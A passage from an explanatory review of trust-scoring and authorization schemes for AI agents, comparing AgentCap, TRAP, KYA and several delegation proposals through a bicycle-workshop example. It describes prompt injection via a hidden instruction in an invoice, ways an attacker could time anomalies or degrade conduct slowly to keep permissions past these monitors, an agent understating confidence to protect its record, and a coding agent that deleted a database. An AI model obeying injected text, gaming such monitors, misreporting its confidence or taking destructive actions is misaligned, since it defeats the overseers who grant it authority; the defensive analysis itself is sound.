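Larsen and Moghaddam's main measure of a trial's success could make this worse. It is the time a skill takes to reach full autonomy, so a manager who wants a good result has a reason to approve quickly. Larsen and Moghaddam would check this measure against how often performance declines and how often the company has to undo a change, but these checks help only if someone notices the failures.

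The workshop can get better evidence after an order, when its mechanics find out whether the brake discs fit, whatever the reviewer thought of the draft. This takes time, so an order shouldn't count until someone has used the parts.

Random checks also help, but the evidence from them builds up slowly. If a share p of all orders is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 10 percent, 30 checks would all come out clean only about 4 percent of the time, so 30 clean checks are good evidence that the rate is below 10 percent. To show with similar confidence that it is below 1 percent, the workshop would need about 300 clean checks. If the agent places 20 orders a week and someone checks a tenth of them, that would take almost three years. The workshop could check more orders at first, or let the agent order freely only where the workshop can tolerate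 a mistake.

### Named states or a number

The workshop's owner cannot decide what to do from a score of 580 alone, because the agent may have been idle over the weekend, broken a rule or worked with another agent that had broken one. She could find the cause in the logs, but the agent's ring is the same in all three cases.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, prefer a few explicit states, such as normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed, to opaque trust scores, because they want operators to have a clear status they can understand and audit. Specific events, such as repeated refusals by the policy engine, suspicious patterns of tool use and failed integrity checks, move an agent between states. In their design, the purchasing agent might be "restricted" because it had tried three times to order electric motors. The owner would know what to investigate, and the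 agent's state would not change just because a quiet weekend had passed.

Scores also have good arguments in their favour. Microsoft argues that simply dividing agents into trusted and untrusted does not suit systems that constantly change. A score can add up weak evidence, such as ten slightly late orders, when no single event would justify a restriction. It also lets a company set a separate threshold for each action without adding more states. For a typical business, Microsoft suggests requiring 200 points to read data, 500 to change it, 700 to release software and 900 for administration.

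Microsoft's argument is weaker against Sharma and Shah's design, because four states offer more choice than a division into trusted and untrusted. The two approaches also overlap. Microsoft's rings are four states based on a score, and a rule about "repeated" refusals needs a count and a threshold. Sharma and Shah accept that a series of permitted actions can do harm together, and that detecting this may require classifiers whose results are only probable. An agent in their design could therefore become "restricted" because of a score. The company can avoid much of the confusion by recording the event behind each change of state, and by not removing an agent's permissions because of silence alone.

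## AgentCap and TRAP: rules that turn conduct into permissions

Microsoft's documents contain several conflicting rules for scoring an agent, so the same record can lead to different permissions in different versions of the toolkit. AgentCap and TRAP, two research designs from November 2026, have fully specified rules, so anyone can calculate what would happen to an honest agent or a patient attacker. AgentCap updates a trust score after every action and withdraws permissions as the score falls. TRAP sorts agents into six levels of authority, which they gain slowly but can lose immediately.

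### A gate between the agent and its tools

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that checks every action an agent proposes before it reaches a tool. If the action passes, the gate issues a signed token for that action alone. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. To get it, the agent must have looked up the balance, must state an approved purpose and must have a trust score of at least 0.8.

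The gate also checks where the recipient's name came from. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent opens an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. The language model may follow the instruction and request the transfer. The gate blocks the payment because the stranger's name appears only in the invoice, not in the owner's instructions or other trusted data.

The blocked request also lowers the agent's trust score t, which runs from 0 to 1. AgentCap has one rule for normal outcomes and another for anomalies:

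after a normal outcome: new t = t + r(1 − t)

after an anomaly: new t = t(1 − d)

An anomaly is a request the gate refuses or a completed action the surrounding system labels suspicious. By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, r is 0.01 and d is 0.3. A normal outcome therefore closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly cuts the score by 30 percent.

| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | What a new agent loses |
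|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.560 | New tokens for sending money, under the banking policy |
| 2 | 0.392 | Authority to write data |
| 3 | 0.274 | All permissions, and AgentCap puts it in a sandbox |

AgentCap issues no tokens to an agent in the sandbox, so the agent cannot earn back trust by working. A person would presumably have to release it.

A long good record gives an agent little protection. An agent with a score close to 1 enters the sandbox after its fourth anomaly instead of its third. This would have suited a case like xz Utils, where the beta rule would have barely lowered Jia Tan's score after the backdoor.

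*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for protecting agents' shared memory from false entries, gives much more weight to a long record. Agents start with a score of 1.0 and can no longer write or delete once it falls below 0.3. Flagged content lowers a new agent's score by 0.03, but the effect of each signal shrinks as the agent's history grows. By calculation, a new agent would lose these permissions after 27 flagged entries in a row, while an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and a score of 1.0 could make almost 290 before losing them.

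### What false alarms do to an honest agent

The figures in this part are calculations from AgentCap's rule, not results that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report.

One anomaly takes a new agent from 0.80 to 0.56, which widens its gap to 1 from 0.20 to 0.44. Each normal outcome multiplies the gap by 0.99, so the agent needs n normal outcomes to recover, where

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20

The smallest n that satisfies this is 79. If the purchasing agent completes 20 actions a day, one false alarm would prevent it from sending money for four working days.

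Now suppose false alarms keep occurring, and let f be their share of all outcomes. On average, the score settles where gains and losses cancel out:

(1 − f) × r × (1 − t) = f × d × t

which gives

t = (1 − f)r / [(1 − f)r + fd]

| False alarms | Average score of an innocent agent |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.23 |

These averages leave out the thresholds, which make matters worse. If every 20th outcome were a false alarm, the seventh false alarm, at outcome 140, would push the score just below 0.3 and put the agent in the sandbox. An innocent agent can average at least 0.8, the score required to send money, only if it has fewer than one false alarm in about 120 outcomes.

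Other designs also let trust fall faster than it rises. In *DynaTrust* (2026), one clearly malicious action can destroy trust in an agent, which then needs a long run of good interactions to recover it. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) modifies the beta rule so that old evidence fades and each failure counts several times. With a penalty of 3, trust settles at 0.75 for an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and at about 0.13 for one that succeeds 30 percent of the time.

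AgentCap's long-run average has the same form, with d/r = 30 in place of the penalty of 3. An agent with a 5 percent failure rate would average 0.86 under the milder rule and 0.39 under AgentCap. The harsher rule is reasonable if most anomalies are real attacks, but it removes many honest agents if most are mistakes.

A patient attacker can also exploit the slow recovery. If an agent causes one anomaly after every 79 normal outcomes, its score always returns to 0.8 and it never loses its authority to write data. A harmful action that the gate permits and nobody labels as suspicious counts as a normal outcome and raises the score.

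### Refusals that cause more refusals

AgentCap counts every refusal as an anomaly, including refusals caused by low trust. Suppose a false alarm has lowered the purchasing agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then tries to pay a genuine invoice. The gate refuses because the payment requires a score of 0.8, and the refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.392. If the agent tries again, its score falls to 0.274 and it enters the sandbox.

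The agent receives a reason for each refusal, so a capable agent might do other work instead of asking again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have good reason to count refusals, because an attacker looking for gaps in the policy will usually cause several. But an outsider could exploit the rule by sending the workshop three invoices with hidden instructions. If the agent obeyed each one, the gate would block all three payments and then disable the agent. The owner may want an agent that is so easy to trick to be disabled, but the rule also lets a stranger stop her orders.

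*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source governance system for agents, avoids this loop. Its checks report misbehaviour, but the resulting score does not affect whether they permit the next action. Quadri wanted to prevent earlier misbehaviour from blocking legitimate later actions. This makes containment slower, because a series of suspicious requests does not by itself make the checks stricter.

### The sweep of 23 settings

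Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied one part of the trust rule at a time and counted how many anomalies it took to put an agent in the sandbox.

| Setting varied | Values tested | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per anomaly, d | From 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 | 10 at 0.1; 5 at 0.2; 3 at 0.3; 2 from 0.4 to 0.6; 1 at 0.7 |
| Recovery rate, r | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 each time |
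| Threshold for partial loss of permissions | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 each time |
| Threshold for the sandbox | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

The gate approved the legitimate request in every trial. This is weak evidence of how it would treat honest agents, because each trial included only one such request and no long period of ordinary work with occasional false alarms. The request must also have needed less trust than a bank transfer, since agents that started at 0.6 could not have sent money. The recovery rate made no difference because the anomalies came in a row, with no chance for the agents to recover between them.

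The tests of the whole gate are stronger. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran them with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which documents or tool results contain malicious instructions. The last column gives the loss on tasks without an attack.

| Tasks and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
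| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each result comes from a single run, so random variation could explain small differences but not the large fall in attacks. The experiment does not show how much the trust score contributed. The checks on purposes and recipients could have stopped many of these attacks without it.

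The last column matters for the trust rule because the gate sometimes refuses a call the agent would otherwise have completed. If such refusals also happen in ordinary use, each one cuts an honest agent's score by 30 percent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not report a false-alarm rate per action, so readers can't check the table of averages above against their data.

### TRAP's six levels

TRAP, short for Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, gives an agent a level of authority from 0 to 5. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, calculate a readiness score g from three numbers between 0 and 1:

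g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T is the current estimate of how far the agent can be trusted, S is how stable its operation is, and R is the risk of the situation. TRAP takes these numbers from other monitoring software.

If the purchasing agent has T = 0.7, S = 0.8 and R = 0.2, its score is 0.35 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.55, which corresponds to level 3.

| Level | Matching score | Score needed to rise to the next level |
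|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 to below 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 to below 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 to below 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.65 to below 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 or above | |

TRAP recalculates the score at regular intervals and then applies three rules in order:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already at or below that level.
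2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, TRAP counts one qualifying observation. After three in a row, the agent rises by one level.
3. In all other cases, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

The highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80, but rising from level 4 to level 5 requires 0.85, so no agent can earn level 5. An agent could hold that level only by starting with a perfect score.

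### A sudden decline

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that requires three qualifying observations to lower a level as well as to raise it. They ran both rules on the same 100 simulated traces, each a sequence of values for T, S and R over 100 intervals. Trust and stability dropped suddenly at interval 40, and risk rose. Conditions began to improve at interval 60.

| Result | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
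|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first cut in authority | 0 intervals | 2.00 intervals |
| Delay before the first rise during recovery | 10.72 intervals | 17.14 intervals |
| Rises during recovery while trust was below 0.60 | 55.5% | 48.0% |

TRAP reacts faster to the decline because it is designed not to wait for further observations. Its faster recovery is less impressive than the averages suggest. In a direct comparison on 99 traces, TRAP raised the agent's level sooner on 34 and at the same time on the other 65.

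The recovery measure also counts the first rise in level, not the return to the old level. Suppose a score falls from 0.62 to 0.32 and stays there for a while. TRAP moves the agent from level 3 to level 1. The symmetric rule lowers it only to level 2, because a second cut would need a score below 0.30. As conditions improve, TRAP grants its first rise after three readings of at least 0.40, while the symmetric rule needs readings of 0.55. The agent under TRAP "recovers" sooner, but only to level 2, where the agent under the symmetric rule has been since its first cut. Cases like this may account for some of the difference.

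Using only one of the three signals also caused problems. A version of TRAP that used only the risk signal took 2.28 intervals to grant its first rise during recovery, but it had granted 24 percent of its rises during the decline.

The experiment also gives no basis for choosing 0.10 as the size of drop that triggers a cut. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 produced the same delay and recovery time, because the simulated decline was larger than all three.

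### A slow decline

TRAP lowers an agent's level only if its score falls by a large amount from one interval to the next. In a calculated example, an agent whose score starts at 0.62 and falls by 0.09 each interval keeps its level, however far the score falls in total.

| Interval | Score | Level that matches the score | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
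| 1 | 0.53 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If the score stays at 0.17, the symmetric rule lowers the agent to level 1 two intervals later, while TRAP leaves it at level 3 indefinitely. A single fall from 0.62 to 0.17 would have lowered the same agent to level 0 at once.

Shihab and colleagues noticed this consequence after their main experiments and ran one more to measure it. They used the same 100 traces but spread the decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The recovery started 20 intervals after the decline did, and they counted how many of those 20 intervals an agent spent above the level that matched its score. They call this excess authority.

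| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | No changes in level at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

In the slow declines, TRAP did about as badly as a system that never changed an agent's level. It lowered the level in only 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 intervals, and in none when it took 10 or 20. It lowered the level less often in longer declines because the score took longer to fall below the agent's level. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

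An agent's performance could decline slowly for ordinary reasons, for example as its product catalogue goes out of date. An attacker who understood the rule could also worsen the agent's conduct in small steps. AgentCap does not have this particular weakness, because it compares the current score with fixed thresholds regardless of how fast the score fell.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that lowers an agent's level when its score no longer supports it, but they have not tested this. Such a rule could keep TRAP's fast reaction to sudden declines and handle slow declines about as well as the symmetric rule.

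### The same condition with different permissions

The level TRAP assigns an agent depends on how the agent reached its current condition, a property known as path dependence. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, two agents both have a T of 0.68, an S of 0.76 and an R of 0.16, which gives a score of 0.536. One is at level 0 and the other is at level 3 because they had different levels when they reached this condition.

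Part of this gap would close if both agents stayed in the same condition. Under TRAP's rules, the lower agent would reach level 1 after three observations and level 2 after another three. It would then stop because the next rise requires 0.55, so the two agents could behave identically for a year and remain one level apart.

Such differences were common in ordinary simulated runs. Of the conditions that occurred more than once, 46 to 69 percent appeared at two or more levels, depending on how finely the researchers divided the range of conditions. Some of these differences arose because a single agent kept an old level for a while.

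A reputation system should treat agents with different histories differently. The workshop might reasonably give less freedom to an agent that made a serious mistake last month, even if both of its agents work equally well today. But TRAP responds to how fast an agent's score falls rather than to what the agent did, so an agent whose score once fell sharply can end up below one that deteriorated further in small steps. An operator also can't learn much about an agent's present condition from its level. A supplier that saw only "level 3" could not tell whether the agent had earned it recently or kept it through a long decline.

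### More trust for riskier actions

TRAP subtracts the risk of the situation from the score, then gives the agent one level for everything it does, even though an agent may be trustworthy enough to read a catalogue but not to send money. Microsoft's rings partly address this by requiring a higher score for irreversible actions, and AgentCap lets policy authors set a minimum score for each permission.

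Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, call the underlying problem a "trust-authorization mismatch". An agent keeps the permissions someone gave it at the start, although it may since have read a malicious web page or made a bad plan. They propose permitting an action only if

trust / risk ≥ θ

where θ is a safety margin. Multiplying both sides by the risk gives trust ≥ θ × risk, so an action with twice the risk needs twice the trust. If the ratio is high, the agent acts alone. If it is borderline, a person decides, and if it is low, the system refuses.

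The risk of an action is the highest of three values: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how much else it could affect. Taking the highest value prevents a low value from offsetting a high one. A bank transfer may reveal no secrets and affect only one account, but it is still risky if nobody can reverse it.

The next table applies the rule to the purchasing agent, using invented risk values. The agent acts alone if the ratio is 1.2 or more, and the system refuses the action if the ratio is below 1. The agent's trust starts at 0.60 and then falls by 30 percent to 0.42, as it would after one anomaly in AgentCap.

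| Action | Risk | Result at trust 0.60 | Result at trust 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a catalogue | 0.10 | Acts alone (6.0) | Acts alone (4.2) |
| Place an order it can cancel | 0.40 | Acts alone (1.5) | A person decides (1.05) |
| Order custom wheels | 0.55 | A person decides (1.09) | Refused (0.76) |
| Send a payment nobody can reverse | 0.90 | Refused (0.67) | Refused (0.47) |

As trust falls, the agent loses freedom over risky actions and can continue with harmless ones.

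In this survey, Shi and colleagues calculate trust from the reliability of the information the agent is using and the safety of the action it plans, not from its past conduct. In one of their examples, an advertisement contains text that people cannot see but the agent can read, ordering a transfer of money. Trust in the information is 0.09, trust in the plan is 0.3 and the risk is 1, so the ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.027, far below the required 1.5. A good record would not help the agent here, which is sensible because reliable agents can also read malicious text. A supplier deciding whether to grant credit would need the agent's record as well.

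Because trust cannot exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1 can never reach the required margin of 1.5, even with perfect information and a perfect plan. This may be acceptable if such actions always go to a person. In the example, the system asks the user to confirm the transfer, although the survey's general rule would refuse an action with such a low ratio outright.

A comparison of gains and losses gives another reason to require more trust for riskier actions. Suppose an action brings a gain of B if it goes well, causes a loss of L if it goes badly, and goes well with probability p. It is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

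p > L / (L + B)

For an order that would earn the supplier 10 euros, the required probability of good conduct is 50 percent if the supplier could lose 10 euros, 90 percent if it could lose 90, and 99 percent if it could lose 990. As the possible loss grows, the required probability gets closer to 100 percent but never exceeds it. However, a supplier can use this formula only if the agent's score is a realistic probability of good conduct.

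### Weights chosen by judgement

Shihab and colleagues state that they chose TRAP's weights and thresholds by design and did not fit them to data. The choice of weights can change an agent's permissions. For example, an agent with high trust (T = 0.9), low stability (S = 0.4) and a risk value of R = 0.2 scores 0.53 under the standard weights, which matches level 3. Under another set that the researchers tested (0.3 for trust, 0.4 for stability and 0.3 for risk), it scores 0.37, which matches level 2, and their data do not show which level is right.

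KYA's weights also come from judgement. Quadri drew on expert opinion, published guidance and simulated attacks, and says that he has not calibrated the weights against real incidents. In KYA, people, agents and automated services all start with 50 trust points. Each kind of misconduct has a fixed price:

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| A check refuses an action, or the user lacks the role a tool requires | 2 |
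| The agent tries a tool outside its permitted set | 3 |
| The agent leaks data | 10 |
| The agent tries to reach another customer's data | 15 |

An agent with fewer than 15 points falls into KYA's "blocked" band. Four data leaks or twelve attempts to use the wrong tool would put it there if it recovered no points in between. Three such attempts therefore lower its score almost as much as one data leak, whether the leak exposed one email address or a whole customer list.

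Quadri checked KYA against one real incident, in which an autonomous coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database in July 2025. A reconstruction of that agent received 91 out of 100, in the "critical" range, on a separate KYA score that measures the risk of an agent's design before it runs. He describes this as one data point and not a calibration study. It is also easier to give a high risk score to an agent that has already caused an accident than to identify which of many similar agents will cause the next one.

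KYA can suggest new weights after an incident, but a person must approve them. Quadri's software documentation warns developers to "never auto-tune", because a single false alarm could otherwise distort the rules for later decisions. Companies using KYA can make its standard weights stricter but not more lenient. This restriction is safe only if the standard weights are not too strict.

To calibrate such a score, researchers would need to record it for many working agents and then observe what those agents did. If agents with a score of 0.8 cause harm as often as agents with 0.6, a threshold between the two only creates delays. The TRAP simulations cannot show whether higher scores go with less harm, because they involved no agents, tools or harm. A random number generator with one fixed seed produced all 100 traces, and the levels carried no permissions.

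Shihab and colleagues' measure of excess authority is also limited, because it compares an agent's level with the level that matches its readiness score, and they calculate that score with the same weights TRAP uses. The measure can show that the level TRAP assigns does not follow the score during a slow decline, which is a real fault in the rule, but not that an agent with a score of 0.17 is dangerous or that one with 0.62 is safe.

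## Three proposals for using an agent's record in delegation

AgentCap and TRAP both rely on software that monitors an agent closely and feeds its findings into a fixed rule. A workshop cannot monitor an agent that another company runs, so it has to rely on a record of that agent's conduct. Three proposals from 2026 differ on what this record should contain and who should keep it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, would give each agent a public history. Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity, would have each party remember its own dealings. Hsu and colleagues would give relying parties a tested claim about what an agent does reliably, with an expiry date.

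### A public history with private thresholds

In the DeepMind framework, a public ledger could hold an entry for each task an agent completes. The entry would show:

- whether the agent succeeded;
- how much time and computing power it used;
- whether it kept to the deadline and other constraints;
- how good the delegator judged the result to be.

After checking the work, the delegator also signs a receipt certifying that the agent completed a particular task to a particular specification. The agent can show this receipt to other clients.

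A permanent ledger stops an agent from deleting its failures, but it also preserves false entries. One threat in the framework is a client that reports invented failures to drive a competitor's agent out of the market. To discourage false reports, an agent would put down a deposit before starting, and a client that disputed the result would have to match the deposit within a fixed period. A panel of human experts or AI agents would decide any case that software could not. If an error came to light after the dispute period, the agent might owe nothing, but its reputation would still fall. The workshop could therefore correct the record if its brake pads began to squeal after two months.

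The framework compares three ways to build a reputation.

| Model | What a delegator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable ledger | Results, resources used and compliance with constraints | An agent can choose easy tasks |
| Web of trust | Signed credentials from other agents for particular skills | Accomplices can issue credentials to each other |
| Behavioural metrics | How clearly the agent reasons and whether it follows safety rules | A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision |

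*Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges the last problem when it discusses monitoring, but still suggests a transparency score based on the clarity of an agent's reasoning.

Each delegator would compare the evidence with its own threshold for the task. If the workshop hired an agent with no record, it might specify the exact tyre, cap the order at 100 euros and ask for a report after every step. It might ask an agent with a strong record to buy enough tyres for the autumn, let it hire other agents and check only the final delivery. An agent with a high enough reputation could keep a standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as health care, even an agent with a good reputation would get access only for the current task, and in some cases only after a person had approved it.

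The framework sets no thresholds and reports no experiments. Because negotiating, monitoring and verifying cost money, it lets short and harmless tasks skip the procedure. This might incidentally keep some of the easiest tasks out of an agent's record.

### Why easy tasks distort a record

An agent that turns down difficult work can have a higher success rate than one that accepts it. Suppose the workshop is choosing between two purchasing agents, each with 100 past orders.

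| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple orders, such as inner tubes | 90 of 90 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
| Difficult orders, such as brake parts for old bicycles | 4 of 10 correct | 64 of 80 correct |
| Success rate, all orders equal | 94% | 84% |
| Success rate, difficult orders count three times | 85% | 82% |
| Success rate, difficult orders count five times | 79% | 81% |

If each difficult order has a weight of w, the success rate is

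(correct simple orders + w × correct difficult orders) / (all simple orders + w × all difficult orders)

Agent B is just as good as Agent A at simple orders and gets twice the share of difficult ones right, so at equal prices the workshop has no reason to prefer A. But weighting by difficulty ranks B above A only if someone chooses a weight w above about 4.1.

The workshop can avoid this choice by comparing the agents separately on each kind of order. If half of its own orders are difficult, it can expect A to get about 70 percent right and B about 90 percent. A's figure is uncertain because A's record includes only ten difficult orders.

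*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests credentials for particular skills, which would also distinguish orders for brake parts from orders for inner tubes. Someone still has to decide which orders are difficult, and a friendly client could label an order for inner tubes as difficult.

A record can also look better than it should because nobody checked the work carefully. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind of task, in which results count for more if the checks were stricter. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. The other agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts who reviewed the audits by hand judged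 85 percent of them successful. The client ignores the debugging and chooses the second agent, although its total record is much smaller. The client could instead accept the first agent in return for a larger deposit.

Chishti and colleagues have not tested this framework. They rank checks from weak to strong but have not worked out how much stronger one is than another, so they cannot yet calculate how many automated scans should equal one expert review.

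An agent may also influence which tasks it gets through what it tells the user. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of repeated delegation, an agent reports high or low confidence before each task. The user can then pay a fee c to delegate the task, or do it herself with certain success at a higher cost e. Success is worth r to her. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegation pays off in that round when

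pr − c > r − e, or p > 1 − (e − c) / r

With r = 100, e = 30 and c = 10, the agent's chance of success must be above 80 percent. If it reports low confidence and she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how it would have performed. An agent could therefore protect its success rate by reporting low confidence whenever a task looked difficult.

Honest warnings of this kind help the user, so she should not punish every one. The model therefore treats an agent's honesty and ability as separate parts of its reputation. In a real market, a record of the tasks an agent declined would at least show how selective it was.

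### A spending limit across two organisations

Windley starts with delegation inside one organisation. His *Delegation as Data* (2026) presents working code in which a main agent gives a subagent narrower permissions by writing a delegation record that lists the permitted actions, any further limits and an expiry time. Whenever the subagent tries to act, an enforcement program looks up this record, checks that it is still valid and covers the action, and passes the limits to a policy engine. The engine allows or refuses the action regardless of the subagent's instructions.

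This works because the organisation that grants the authority also runs the engine. If the workshop delegates to an agent at another company, it does not control that company's engine. For this case, Windley proposes a "society of agents", in which the receiving agent promises to respect the limits, its own policies enforce that promise, and each party remembers what happened.

Suppose the workshop wants an outside buying service to spend up to 200 euros on tyres by Friday.

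1. The service's agent sends a signed promise that its policy engine will refuse any purchase that takes total spending above the delegated limit. The promise lists the information the engine needs, including the limit, the currency, the expiry time, the price of the next purchase and the amount spent so far.
2. The workshop's agent looks at its memory of earlier dealings with the service and decides whether to believe the promise.
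3. The workshop's agent issues a signed credential for tyres up to 200 euros until Friday.
4. The service's agent orders tyres for 120 euros, and its engine approves. It then tries to spend another 90 euros. The total would be 210 euros, so the engine refuses.
5. The workshop's agent compares the receipts with the promise and stores the result. It may offer a higher limit next time.

The engine has to keep a running total because each purchase is below 200 euros, and separate suppliers could not tell that the purchases together exceed the limit.

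If the service's engine is faulty, or if the service lied about it, this arrangement does not stop the second purchase. The workshop finds out when it sees the receipts or the bill. Windley accepts that agents may break their promises and presents the arrangement as a way to manage risk, not to prevent all fraud. He gives example messages for delegation between organisations but no working implementation.

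### What private memory can and cannot do

Private memory protects the workshop from false ratings, because neither praise from invented customers nor a competitor's invented complaints can change the workshop's own record of the buying service. The workshop also doesn't have to publish what it buys. Two customers may reach different conclusions about the same service, which is reasonable if one needs cheap tyres and the other needs them quickly.

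But the workshop's own memory doesn't help it when it first meets an agent, and doesn't warn other workshops. If the buying service cheats 50 workshops in turn of 200 euros each, it takes 10,000 euros before they have all learned to avoid it. If a shared record alerted every workshop after three complaints, the service would take 600 euros. However, a competitor could then exclude an honest service by filing three false complaints.

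The workshop could warn a few partners it already trusts, but Windley does not explain how parties would exchange such memories or how much weight to give someone else's.

### A reliability claim with an expiry date

In their working draft, Hsu and colleagues describe an Agent Reliability Profile as a claim, supported by evidence, that one deployed agent works reliably within four stated limits. The table shows these limits for an agent that helps a bank sort out payments that have gone wrong.

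| Limit | The bank's agent |
|---|---|
| How independently it works | A person approves every material action |
| Where it works | Problem payments at this bank |
| What it may do | Read data, analyse it, draft text and write internal notes, but not move money or contact customers |
| What contains it | Controls such as restricted credentials, approval steps and logs |

The Profile also names the agent's accountable owner, reports test results and lists unresolved problems. For each important statement, it shows whether the evidence is a measurement, a system setting, a document or only the owner's claim. Some requirements are minimum standards, and an agent that fails one cannot get a Profile, however good its average performance.

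There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank describes its agent without testing it. At Level 2, the bank itself tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor tests it. The overall level is the lowest level reached on any of the four limits, so independent tests of three limits cannot make up for an untested fourth.

The tests also cover the people who supervise the agent. Testers can give reviewers deliberately wrong proposals to see how many they catch, and block these proposals before they do harm. If reviewers approve almost everything without looking, the Profile has to classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. Such a test could expose the tired reviewer who made an unreliable purchasing agent look good.

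Hsu and colleagues keep the Profile separate from identity and authority. The agent's credential can refer to its Profile, but the bank's control system decides whether each action may proceed. An agent that did well in a test of money transfers would still need permission to make one.

In the draft's two detailed examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that normally end a Profile early include:

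- a new area of work;
- a more consequential type of action;
- the removal of an important control;
- a new owner;
- new ways to delegate to other agents;
- a change to the model or surrounding software that could affect tested behaviour.

When the vendor of the bank's agent releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has repeated the tests. This requires frequent testing, especially if the vendor updates the model often. An ERC-8004 rating, by contrast, remains in place when an owner replaces the model.

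A Profile would also leave out whether the workshop pays its invoices, which the bicycle supplier needs to know. It could show that the purchasing agent stays below 500 euros, but the supplier would still want a payment history.

Hsu and colleagues have not yet compiled Profiles for a range of real agents. They plan to start by testing whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same terms. They also say it is an open question which of a Profile's measures best predict real incidents. Until that is known, a relying party cannot tell how much safer an agent with a better Profile is.

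### Who gets the mark when a sub-agent fails

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent hires the buying service's tyre agent. The tyre agent hires a warehouse agent from a third company, and the warehouse agent orders the wrong size. The failure could count against the warehouse agent, the tyre agent that chose it, either of the companies that run them, or the language model that made the mistake.

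*Intelligent AI Delegation* assigns responsibility along the chain of contracts. The purchasing agent holds the tyre agent liable, and the tyre agent then seeks compensation from the warehouse agent. The tyre agent must check the warehouse agent's work and pass on signed evidence of it, so it cannot excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor.

For long chains, the framework adds "liability firebreaks", agreed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything later agents do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The second option could leave the workshop's owner responsible for a chain she doesn't understand. The framework itself warns against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame.

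These rules mainly determine who pays. They do not specify how much reputation each agent should lose, or whether its operator and model should lose any. The framework does warn that agents built on the same few models may fail together.

Windley gives no special rule for sub-agents. If each party keeps its own memory, the workshop would remember the tyre agent's failure and the buying service would remember the warehouse agent's, but the warehouse agent's other customers would not learn about its failure.

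Promise theory, which Windley draws on, describes cooperation between independent agents and gives a more explicit answer. According to Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, an agent can promise only its own behaviour, and whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it. He compares the recipient to a catcher, who decides whether to catch the ball. The tyre agent would therefore be responsible for accepting the warehouse agent's work, the purchasing agent for accepting the tyre agent's, and the workshop for using the chain at all. Burgess also gives an agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it. This spreads responsibility over almost everyone, and he expects complicated cases will rarely have a single culprit.

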